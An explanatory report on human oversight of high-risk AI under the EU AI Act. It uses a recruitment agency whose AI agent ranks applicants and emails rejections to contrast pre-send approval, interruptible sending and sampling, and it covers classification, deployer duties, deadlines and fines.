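# Human review of high-risk AI output under the EU AI Act, and why AI systems are not left to send sensitive email on their own

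## What does it mean for a person to review AI output before it takes effect?

Human review of AI output means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a score, a recommendation or a piece of text, and can change or stop it. The review may happen before the output takes effect or afterwards. This timing matters in practice for email, because organisations increasingly use AI systems to write their messages and some also let the systems send them. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

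Suppose a recruitment agency in the EU fills posts for client companies using an AI system licensed from a software firm. For each vacancy, the system reads the applications, ranks the applicants against the job description, and writes an email to each applicant, inviting those at the top to interview and rejecting the rest. It has access to the agency's mail account and could send the emails itself. Two hundred people apply for one post, and the system writes 8 invitations and 192 rejections. One of the rejections is a mistake, because the system misread a foreign degree and ranked a well-qualified applicant near the bottom.

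A system like this is an AI agent with an email-sending tool. A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a list of tools, such as "search the applicant database" or "send email". To use the email tool, the model outputs a request containing a recipient, a subject line and a body. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which produces its next request, until the task is finished. Because ordinary software sends the email, the agency can configure it to send immediately, after a set delay or only once a person approves.

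### Four arrangements

The recruiter may write the emails herself with the system's help. She sees the ranking and the system's suggested wording, but she decides whom to reject and sends the emails. With this kind of assisted writing, the mistaken rejection goes out only if she reaches the same wrong conclusion herself or accepts the ranking without checking it.

With pre-send approval, the system drafts each email and holds it in a queue until the recruiter approves, edits or rejects it. If she is ill for a week and nobody stands in, no applicant hears anything during that time.

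Interruptible sending reverses that default. Each email waits for, say, thirty minutes and then goes out unless the recruiter stops it, whether or not she has read it.

Reviewing a sample afterwards takes the least of her time. All 200 emails go out at once, and on Friday she reads 20 picked at random. The mistaken rejection has a one in ten chance of being among them. If it is, she can write to the applicant and ask the software firm to fix the fault, but the applicant will already have had the rejection for days.

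Sending is fully autonomous when an AI system chooses the recipient and the content and sends the message before a person has seen it. With sampling afterwards, all 200 emails are sent this way. With interruptible sending, so is each email that nobody opens within its half hour, which could be most of them on a busy day.

### Gates and switches

Much of the writing on AI would call all four arrangements "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the phrase for people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. The phrase is this broad because it has separate histories in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Even the Friday sample might qualify under that usage, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether the mistaken email is sent.

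In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, offer a narrower definition based on cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

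Whether the recruiter is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens if she does nothing. Under assisted writing and pre-send approval, no email is sent until she acts, so she is in the loop. Under interruptible sending and sampling afterwards, emails are sent even if she does nothing, so she is on the loop. A mandatory sign-off still puts her in the loop, even if it has become routine.

An older scale, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it gives the human limited time to veto the action. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this difference as one more increment, although the human now has a different kind of role. The agency could easily miss the change too, because the approval and veto screens might show the same draft with nearly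 the same buttons. But if the reviewer's attention lapses, the approval screen leaves an applicant waiting, while the veto screen lets a wrong rejection go out.

Being on the loop also comes in several versions, depending on when the person can act. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when the person can still stop the output under review, as with the thirty-minute delay, and asynchronous when the person reviews what the system has already done and can only change what it does next. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the term asynchronous for tutors who read logs of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The Friday sample is also asynchronous. In the anticipatory version, the person sets limits beforehand, such as letting the system email applicants but never clients, and revises them with experience.

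Baum and Laux classify decisions that go out only after a batch review as on the loop, calling them "synchronous with latency". But under their own sign-off rule, the classification should depend on what releases the batch. If the 192 rejections cannot go out until the recruiter releases them, her approval is required, whereas if a timer releases them at five o'clock, she can only stop them before then.

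Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which process is meant. The agency's recruiter may approve every email, which puts her in the loop for sending, but have no part in the ranking that decided who gets which email. She can correct the tone of the mistaken rejection, approve it, and never learn that the system misread a degree. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that needs confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route. An agency that uses agents has to choose which process a person reviews. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. Sending an email is a single, identifiable action, so the agency can let the intermediate steps run and require approval before the email is sent. The recruiter's review will then be only as good as the information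 she gets about those steps.

The causal test also puts assisted writing and pre-send approval in the same class, although the recruiter does quite different work in each. Baum and Laux's second dimension is whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. A recruiter who reads the applications before looking at the ranking brings her own judgement. If she knows the applicants only through the system's summaries, she has much less basis for questioning a draft, and this can happen whether she writes with the system's help or approves its emails before they are sent.

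### In the loop without oversight

Baum and Laux conclude, contrary to ordinary usage, that a person can be in the loop and still provide no oversight. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process, and in a position to intervene in it, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The overseer works from outside the process, so oversight is a form of being on the loop. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 192 times without reading is necessary to the process, because no rejection is sent until she clicks, but she monitors nothing. A prepared colleague who watches the outgoing mail and has the authority to halt it may protect applicants better.

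One person can do both jobs, and in a small agency there may be nobody else. Baum and Laux accept this but see a conflict in it, because the same person has to keep the queue moving and is supposed to distrust the outputs in it. They suggest having a second, independent person look for patterns across many outputs, such as a run of rejected foreign degrees. Alternatively, the software can show the reviewer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

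The argument is conceptual and rests on no experiment. Baum and Laux also say that they are not interpreting the AI Act's own terms, so a court could well find that a careful approver is exercising oversight in the legal sense. Their practical claim, that a record of approvals is poor evidence of judgement, seems to matter more than whether oversight must by definition come from outside the process, and it holds under either definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* supports the same claim for a different reason. It describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, which degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. It also describes a weakness in monitoring, which relies on people staying vigilant even though their vigilance declines.

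### Who has duties under the AI Act, and from when

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider, in the example the software firm, develops an AI system or commissions its development, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, here the agency, uses the system under its own authority for a professional purpose. If the agency had built its own agent for sifting CVs on top of a general-purpose AI assistant, it would probably count as a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) lists this among the ways an ordinary user of AI takes on the provider's heavier duties.

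The duties under the Act depend on a system's risk level, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. It permits high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software for recruitment, under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems mostly carry transparency duties, and the Act does not regulate systems with minimal or no risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is on the list of uses in Annex III, which includes recruitment. Adding a human approver does not remove a system from that list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

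Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards for compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated research note, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

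| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
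| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Act therefore does not oblige the recruitment agency to assign competent people to oversee its ranking system until December 2027 (Articles 14 and 26). The agency already has a milder duty under Article 4, which requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. Since the July amendment, the article has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

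The wait may be much longer for some systems. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model was. If the software firm started selling its ranking system in 2026 and didn't change the design, the agency could still use it in 2028 without the high-risk duties. AI products seldom go that long unchanged, so the exemption may cover fewer systems than it seems to. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

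None of these dates applies specifically to email, because the AI Act has no rule about it. No article forbids an AI system from sending a message or requires a person to approve one first. The Act's oversight duty concerns the high-risk system as a whole. On Baum and Laux's reading, that duty calls for a capable switch, which interruptible sending might in principle provide. An organisation that refuses to let AI send sensitive email unattended must therefore be relying on something else, whether another statute, the rules of a profession, a supplier's contract terms or its own policy. A company policy binds only that company, while a statute may cover a whole subject and apply whatever the channel. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", whether a rejected applicant learns of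 the decision by email or by post. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read this wording as requiring a person in the loop.

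## When does an AI system that writes or sends email count as high-risk?

An AI system that writes or sends email is high-risk under the AI Act if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Annex III does not list email or any other medium, so the recruitment agency's system would still be high-risk if it printed its rejections and posted them. A tool that only lays out newsletters is not high-risk, however many people receive them.

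The high-risk rule for regulated products, Article 6(1), rarely matters for office correspondence. Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses in each area count. A desk-booking tool for employees, for example, relates to employment but matches none of the listed uses. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it.

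The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Providers must define it before they put a system on the market, so the Act classifies whole systems, not individual emails. An email can be "high-risk" only in the loose sense that a high-risk system produced it.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the fullest account of which AI systems count as high-risk. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use it as a starting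 point.

### Jobs, credit, insurance and benefits

Point 4(a) of the employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, the filtering of applications and the evaluation of candidates. In its draft, the European Commission reads "evaluate" broadly enough to include systems that appreciably influence who gets the job, even if they do not determine it. A ranking that recruiters are free to override is therefore still high-risk. Point 4(b) covers systems that make decisions on workers' terms of employment, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, or monitor their performance. An AI system that answers requests for leave would probably fall under point 4(b), because the Commission gives the denial of leave as an example of a decision on terms. A system that sets lunch breaks within a shift would not be covered.

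Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. The Commission limits the point to systems used to decide access to essential services, such as mortgages, consumer loans, housing, electricity and telecommunications. Holiday loans, premium credit cards and credit for trading in securities are not covered, but a provider that relies on this exclusion has to show that its system serves only such purposes. The Act itself exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

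Point 5(c) covers only life and health insurance, not car or home insurance, and applies only to assessing a person's risk and setting the price. The Commission excludes claims management, so an AI system that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid and calculates the payment is not high-risk under the draft, even though a refused claim may hurt a sick customer far more than a higher premium would have.

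Point 5(a), on public benefits, applies only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that handles housing applications for a city. It covers AI systems used to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission also includes systems used to prioritise eligible people, since priority affects when they get help and sometimes whether they get it.

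### Exceptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3). All four describe work that does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the European Commission wants them read narrowly. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Likely exempt | Likely not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sending each applicant a personalised acknowledgement | Labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" for a decision |
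| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing a promotion report after the manager has decided | Replacing a person's solution with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

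A chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age can be exempt, but one that answers the officer's legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision.

Having a person approve a system's output does not take the system off the Annex III list, and it does not by itself earn an exemption. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Involvement counts only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. For example, the Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer, partly because the officer must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A recruiter's approval of each rejection does not show that the system's task is minor, because the ranking has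 already shaped the decision by the time she sees the draft.

For election campaigns, however, human review before delivery does affect the classification. Point 8(b) of Annex III covers systems for influencing votes only if people are directly exposed to the output. A chatbot that tries to win voters over is therefore high-risk, whereas a tool that drafts campaign messages for a party to review and deliver is not.

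Systems that profile people can't use any of the exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or finances. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. Ranking applicants by suitability almost certainly is, so the software firm could not use the exception for preparatory tasks.

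A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless parts. If the parts together influence decisions about individuals in a listed use, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system, and it specifically mentions AI agents. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the decision. In the recruitment agency's mistaken rejection, the fault lay in the step that read a foreign degree. That step could be exempt if sold separately, because the draft treats sorting degrees into standard categories, without giving them any weight, as a preparatory task. In the agency's system, however, the step feeds a ranking, so both it and the step that writes the emails share the ranking's high-risk classification.

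A provider that claims an exception has to document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. The record must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why Annex III covers it, which condition for the exception applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, under requirements that the July amendment simplified. The Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. National authorities can demand the assessment at any time and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

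### General-purpose assistants

Many organisations write their email with a general-purpose assistant. Under the draft, such an assistant can count as high-risk even if its provider never mentions recruitment or credit. If the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem its purpose to include them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider advertises the assistant for sifting CVs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and adds that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

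This part of the draft looks open to challenge because it treats a foreseeable use as intended if nobody excluded it. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose.

Whether a system is high-risk also affects who has the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes them on if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the recruitment agency replaces its specialist software with a general assistant that ranks the applicants and writes the rejections. If the assistant's provider has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere, the agency has changed the assistant's purpose and takes on the duties as the provider of a high-risk system. If the provider has not excluded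 recruitment and the Commission's presumption holds, the assistant was already high-risk, and the agency seems to remain a deployer, which leaves the duties with the assistant's provider.

Data Protection Report argues that using a general tool for a high-risk purpose can be enough to make an organisation the provider of a high-risk system, even without any technical change. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point. From December 2027, the provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, assess and declare its conformity, and affix the CE mark. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chat window and asks for the best ten could unintentionally make her employer subject to these obligations. Data Protection Report therefore advises deployers to have a policy against such use and, ideally,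 technical controls that prevent it.

### Five emails

A meeting reminder is almost never high-risk. No entry in Annex III covers a reminder of a sales call, and a calendar program that sends reminders by a fixed rule may not be an AI system. A reminder of a job interview comes closer because it is part of recruitment. But the European Commission exempts a system that proposes interview times, sends reminders and passes on requests for things like a sign language interpreter, because its purpose is purely logistical. The exemption would no longer apply if the system also chose whom to interview.

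A rejection based on an AI ranking comes from a high-risk system, even if a recruiter approves it. A separate AI tool that only improves the wording of the letter is not high-risk if the recruiter read the applications, made the decision and wrote the letter herself. The draft gives no example of a tool that writes the whole letter after she decides, but an exemption seems likely because the tool has no influence on the selection. A tool that helps an applicant tailor her CV to the vacancy is outside the employment entry, even if it improves her chances, because she uses it on her own behalf and the employer has no control over it.

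Whether a loan refusal involves a high-risk system depends mainly on whether AI assessed the borrower's creditworthiness. A system that does this for mortgages or ordinary consumer loans is high-risk. The exceptions are systems that assess companies, even where the owner personally backs the loan, or that handle only non-essential credit such as holiday loans. A separate system that only explains the decision or handles the customer's complaint about it is outside the high-risk entry for creditworthiness, as long as it does not reassess the borrower. The scoring system stays high-risk even if a credit agency runs it and the bank only buys the score.

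A reply to a benefits claimant is harder to classify, because the classification depends on what the system can do with her question. If she asks which office is dealing with her claim, the system doesn't evaluate her eligibility to answer, and the Commission doesn't count systems that only route applications as high-risk. If she asks whether she still qualifies and the system works out an answer from her file, it is evaluating her eligibility and is high-risk. Since the Act classifies the system as a whole, a provider that intends it to answer both kinds of question has to treat it as high-risk. A tool that only translates her letter can be exempt, but one that flags her claim as possibly fraudulent is high-risk, even though an official then investigates. The same reply from a private charity is outside point 5(a), unless the charity is acting for a public authority.

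An AI system that writes sales messages normally falls outside Annex III, even if it tailors them to the customer. The Commission gives personalised marketing as an example, provided that it plays no part in assessing creditworthiness. Software that infers a customer's mood from the words of her email is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, but it would be if it used her typing rhythm. The system can fall within Annex III because of what a message promotes. Point 4(a) applies if the message advertises a job vacancy to people the system has picked out by their characteristics, and point 5(c) applies if it quotes a life insurance premium that the system has calculated for the recipient.

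### Duties outside the high-risk class

A provider whose system is not high-risk does not have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements. Its customers must still follow other laws, such as the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and Article 50 of the AI Act applies whatever the risk class. Under Article 50(1), which already applies, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are final but not binding, include email among the channels for such interaction. One message and one reply count as direct interaction, even if the AI system writes first. Article 50(1) does not cover systems that cannot take part in an exchange, or traditional out-of-office replies,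 which involve no AI.

AI agents that manage correspondence must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A provider often can't predict whether customers will use its agent to write to people. In that case, the European Commission expects the provider to build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

Human review matters more for the duty to disclose than for classification. The duty does not apply if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the AI's text and are themselves the main correspondents. It still applies if someone merely could have stepped in. Suppose the recruitment agency's system also answers applicants' replies. An answer that the recruiter reads, corrects and sends needs no AI notice, but one that the system sends automatically after thirty minutes does. An answer that she approves without reading presumably needs one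 too, though an applicant could not tell that she hadn't read it.

Two further duties concern the text itself. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, except where the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user wrote. Article 50(4) requires deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. A city's newsletter about contaminated drinking water might count as such a publication, though an email to one applicant hardly would. The city would not have to label the newsletter if it had gone through human review or editorial control and someone held editorial responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), commenting on the May draft of the guidelines, warns that this exception requires substantive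 editorial oversight with clear accountability, and that having a person "check" the text is not enough.

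## What must a deployer do for human oversight to satisfy the AI Act?

A deployer of a high-risk AI system must put competent people in charge of overseeing it and give them the authority to act. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the risk, but it does not require a person to approve every output. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which it requires people to confirm a result before the deployer acts on it. These duties apply to Annex III systems, such as the recruitment agency's, from 2 December 2027.

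Article 14 governs what the provider builds, and Article 26 governs how the deployer uses it. The agency needs to know both, because its recruiter can only use the controls and information that the software firm gives her.

### What the provider has to build

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from foreseeable misuse, so the software firm must account for a recruiter who treats the ranking as final. Article 14(4) lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

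The people overseeing the system must understand what it can and cannot do well enough to notice when it malfunctions. The software firm would have to warn the agency if the system handles some foreign degrees badly. But a warning in a manual won't show the recruiter which of 192 rejections is wrong, so the firm might also have the system flag every application with a qualification it could not match.

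The people overseeing the system must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act particularly mentions systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, such as one that ranks applicants. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, suggests in its guide to Article 14 that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether users notice. The software firm could put a few badly misranked applicants in a practice batch and count how many the recruiter catches. AESIA wants this mode limited to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause harm.

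The third point is interpreting the output correctly. If the screen shows only that an applicant scored 41 out of 100, the recruiter can't tell whether the candidate is weak or the system misread the application. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the result to change. For the mistaken rejection, the explanation might be that the applicant would have ranked third with a recognised degree, which would help the recruiter find the fault.

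Overseers must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Before the emails go out, the recruiter can ignore the ranking or move an applicant up. Reversing a rejection is harder once the applicant has read it, because the recruiter can then only reopen the application and apologise.

The last point is a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Suppose the recruiter notices the problem with degrees after 150 of the 200 emails have been sent. If the button just shuts the program down, she may not know who has heard from the agency. In a safe state, the other 50 emails would presumably stay in the queue, and she would have a list of those already sent.

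Under Article 14(3), the provider may build oversight measures into the software where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software firm might supply the approval queue and the stop button, and write in its instructions that two trained recruiters must share the work. The provider must settle these measures before the system goes on the market, and they must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

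### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, which the July amendment left unchanged. The first is to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. If the software firm's instructions require a person to approve each rejection, the agency has to arrange that, even though Article 14 has no general rule requiring it. The Act may well lead to more pre-send approval through such instructions than through its own oversight rules.

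The agency must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A recruiter who has never dealt with foreign qualifications may lack the competence to catch the misread degree. One who needs her manager's permission to depart from the ranking lacks authority. Support probably includes enough time to read the drafts and someone to ask when a case is unclear.

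McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who this person is. The Act leaves that open. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources, so the agency could choose a recruiter, a manager or an outside contractor, provided the person meets the conditions.

The duty in Article 4 to support AI literacy is milder but broader. It covers all AI systems and extends to contractors who operate them on the organisation's behalf. Until July 2026, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union explained in the amending regulation that such a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. Organisations must still suit their measures to the staff's experience and to the people on whom they use the system. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary"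 competence and training under Article 26. The recruiter will therefore come under both articles, while a receptionist who drafts letters with a chatbot comes under Article 4 alone.

The agency must monitor the system according to the instructions. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even in normal use, it must suspend the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act). After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. One misread degree is probably an error to correct. But if the recruiter finds that the system has put nearly every applicant with a degree from one country near the bottom, the agency has reason to suspect discrimination. It must then suspend the whole system, including the ranking, rather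 than only switch from automatic sending to approval.

Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

The agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 does not require the recruiter to record why she approved a draft. Where the agency controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

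The deployer must tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used in decisions about them. This duty also covers systems that only assist in those decisions, so it still applies if the recruiter reads and approves every email, unlike the notice under Article 50(1). An employer that uses a high-risk system in the workplace, for instance to rank its own staff for promotion, must inform the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. Public authorities must check that a system is in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

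### Impact assessments, explanations and fines

Some deployers must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The recruitment agency is probably not among them. The Commission's *Recital 96* page links public services to tasks in the public interest, in areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Finding staff for private companies resembles none of these. A city that ranks applicants for its own jobs would have to do the assessment, as would a bank that scores mortgage borrowers.

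The assessment describes how, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how the deployer will implement human oversight according to the instructions, and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which can later compare the oversight described with what the deployer did. The deployer also updates the assessment when circumstances change. Since July, deployers have been able to refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

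Deployers will have to use an official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office, the European Commission's department for the Act, published a draft on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems.

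A rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies only when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who approved the rejection without knowing why the system ranked her low would struggle to give that explanation.

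Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that this may limit Article 86's practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, so Article 86 may add most where a person has approved the AI's output.

It is also unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. The July amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them were postponed. An applicant who demanded an explanation today would probably face that objection.

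A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the website Agent Liability EU. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. The July amendment extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. A small agency with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €600,000. This tier of fines does not cover Articles 4, 27 and 86, so the penalties for breaching them depend mainly on national law.

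### Whether every output needs approval

Article 14(5) is the only part of the article that requires people to confirm an output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Article 26(10) covers police use of systems that identify people afterwards, for instance from recorded footage. The police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on such a system's output.

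These special rules are good evidence that the Act contains no general duty for a person to approve each output. Article 14(5) applies "in addition" to the ordinary oversight measures. If those measures already required one person's approval, the legislators would have needed to add only the second person. The general list of oversight measures also includes the power to "reverse" an output, which makes most sense if some outputs take effect before anyone has approved them.

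Approval can still be necessary in some cases, because oversight must be proportionate to the risk. Interruptible sending might satisfy Article 14 for a handful of interview invitations. But if 200 emails were waiting for the same thirty minutes, the recruiter would have nine seconds to check each one, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that she had no effective chance to stop a wrong rejection.

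AESIA leans further towards having a person approve each action beforehand. It acknowledges that this is often impossible when there are very many actions, but usually recommends it for high-risk uses even then. It does not particularly recommend review after the fact, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. In one of its examples, a system proposes how much aid to grant a family, and an official checks each amount before it becomes final. The guide is not binding and leaves the choice to the deployer. It defines "on the loop" as intervention afterwards, so it does not clearly cover a thirty-minute delay during which the recruiter could still stop the email.

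Whatever the arrangement, the legal test is whether people can oversee the system effectively. Debates about human review also often use the word "meaningful". The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines both terms in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), though it states that the paper offers no legal interpretation. It calls oversight meaningful when a person is actively involved, improves the quality of the decisions and can monitor the system in substance, not just as a formality. Effective oversight, by its definition, has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, in particular by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions more reliable and accountable.

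Under both definitions, oversight should lead to better decisions, but the evidence needed for each is different. An inspector could judge whether the recruiter's role is meaningful by looking at her workload, information and powers, but would need to know how many wrong rejections she stops to judge whether it is effective. She might carefully improve dozens of drafts and still miss the misread degree because the software never showed it to her.

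On these definitions, "effective" is the harder test to meet, but Article 14 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively, so a single missed error does not prove a breach. The Supervisor also regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still step in before the output takes effect. This supports having a person approve sensitive emails before they go out, but the Supervisor's view comes from a policy paper and creates no duty under the Act.

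### The draft standard and the missing guidelines

European standards are supposed to give providers a way to test whether oversight is "effective". Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the listing by the German standards body DIN. The European committee must address the comments before it can produce a final version. AESIA's December 2025 guide still listed human oversight under Part 1 of the same series, together with logging and transparency.

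According to the table of contents that DIN has published, the drafters start from risk scenarios and the "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to respond before harm occurs. For the agency's emails, this would be the half hour before sending, or no time if the emails go out immediately. Other clauses cover overload and conflict, reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

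The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for approving each output, though such approval might fall under one of these. But the clause on remote biometric identification includes the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which fits the reading that the Act requires confirmation only for that use. The draft also suggests that the Friday sample could count as an oversight measure for some risks, though probably not a sufficient one for rejections.

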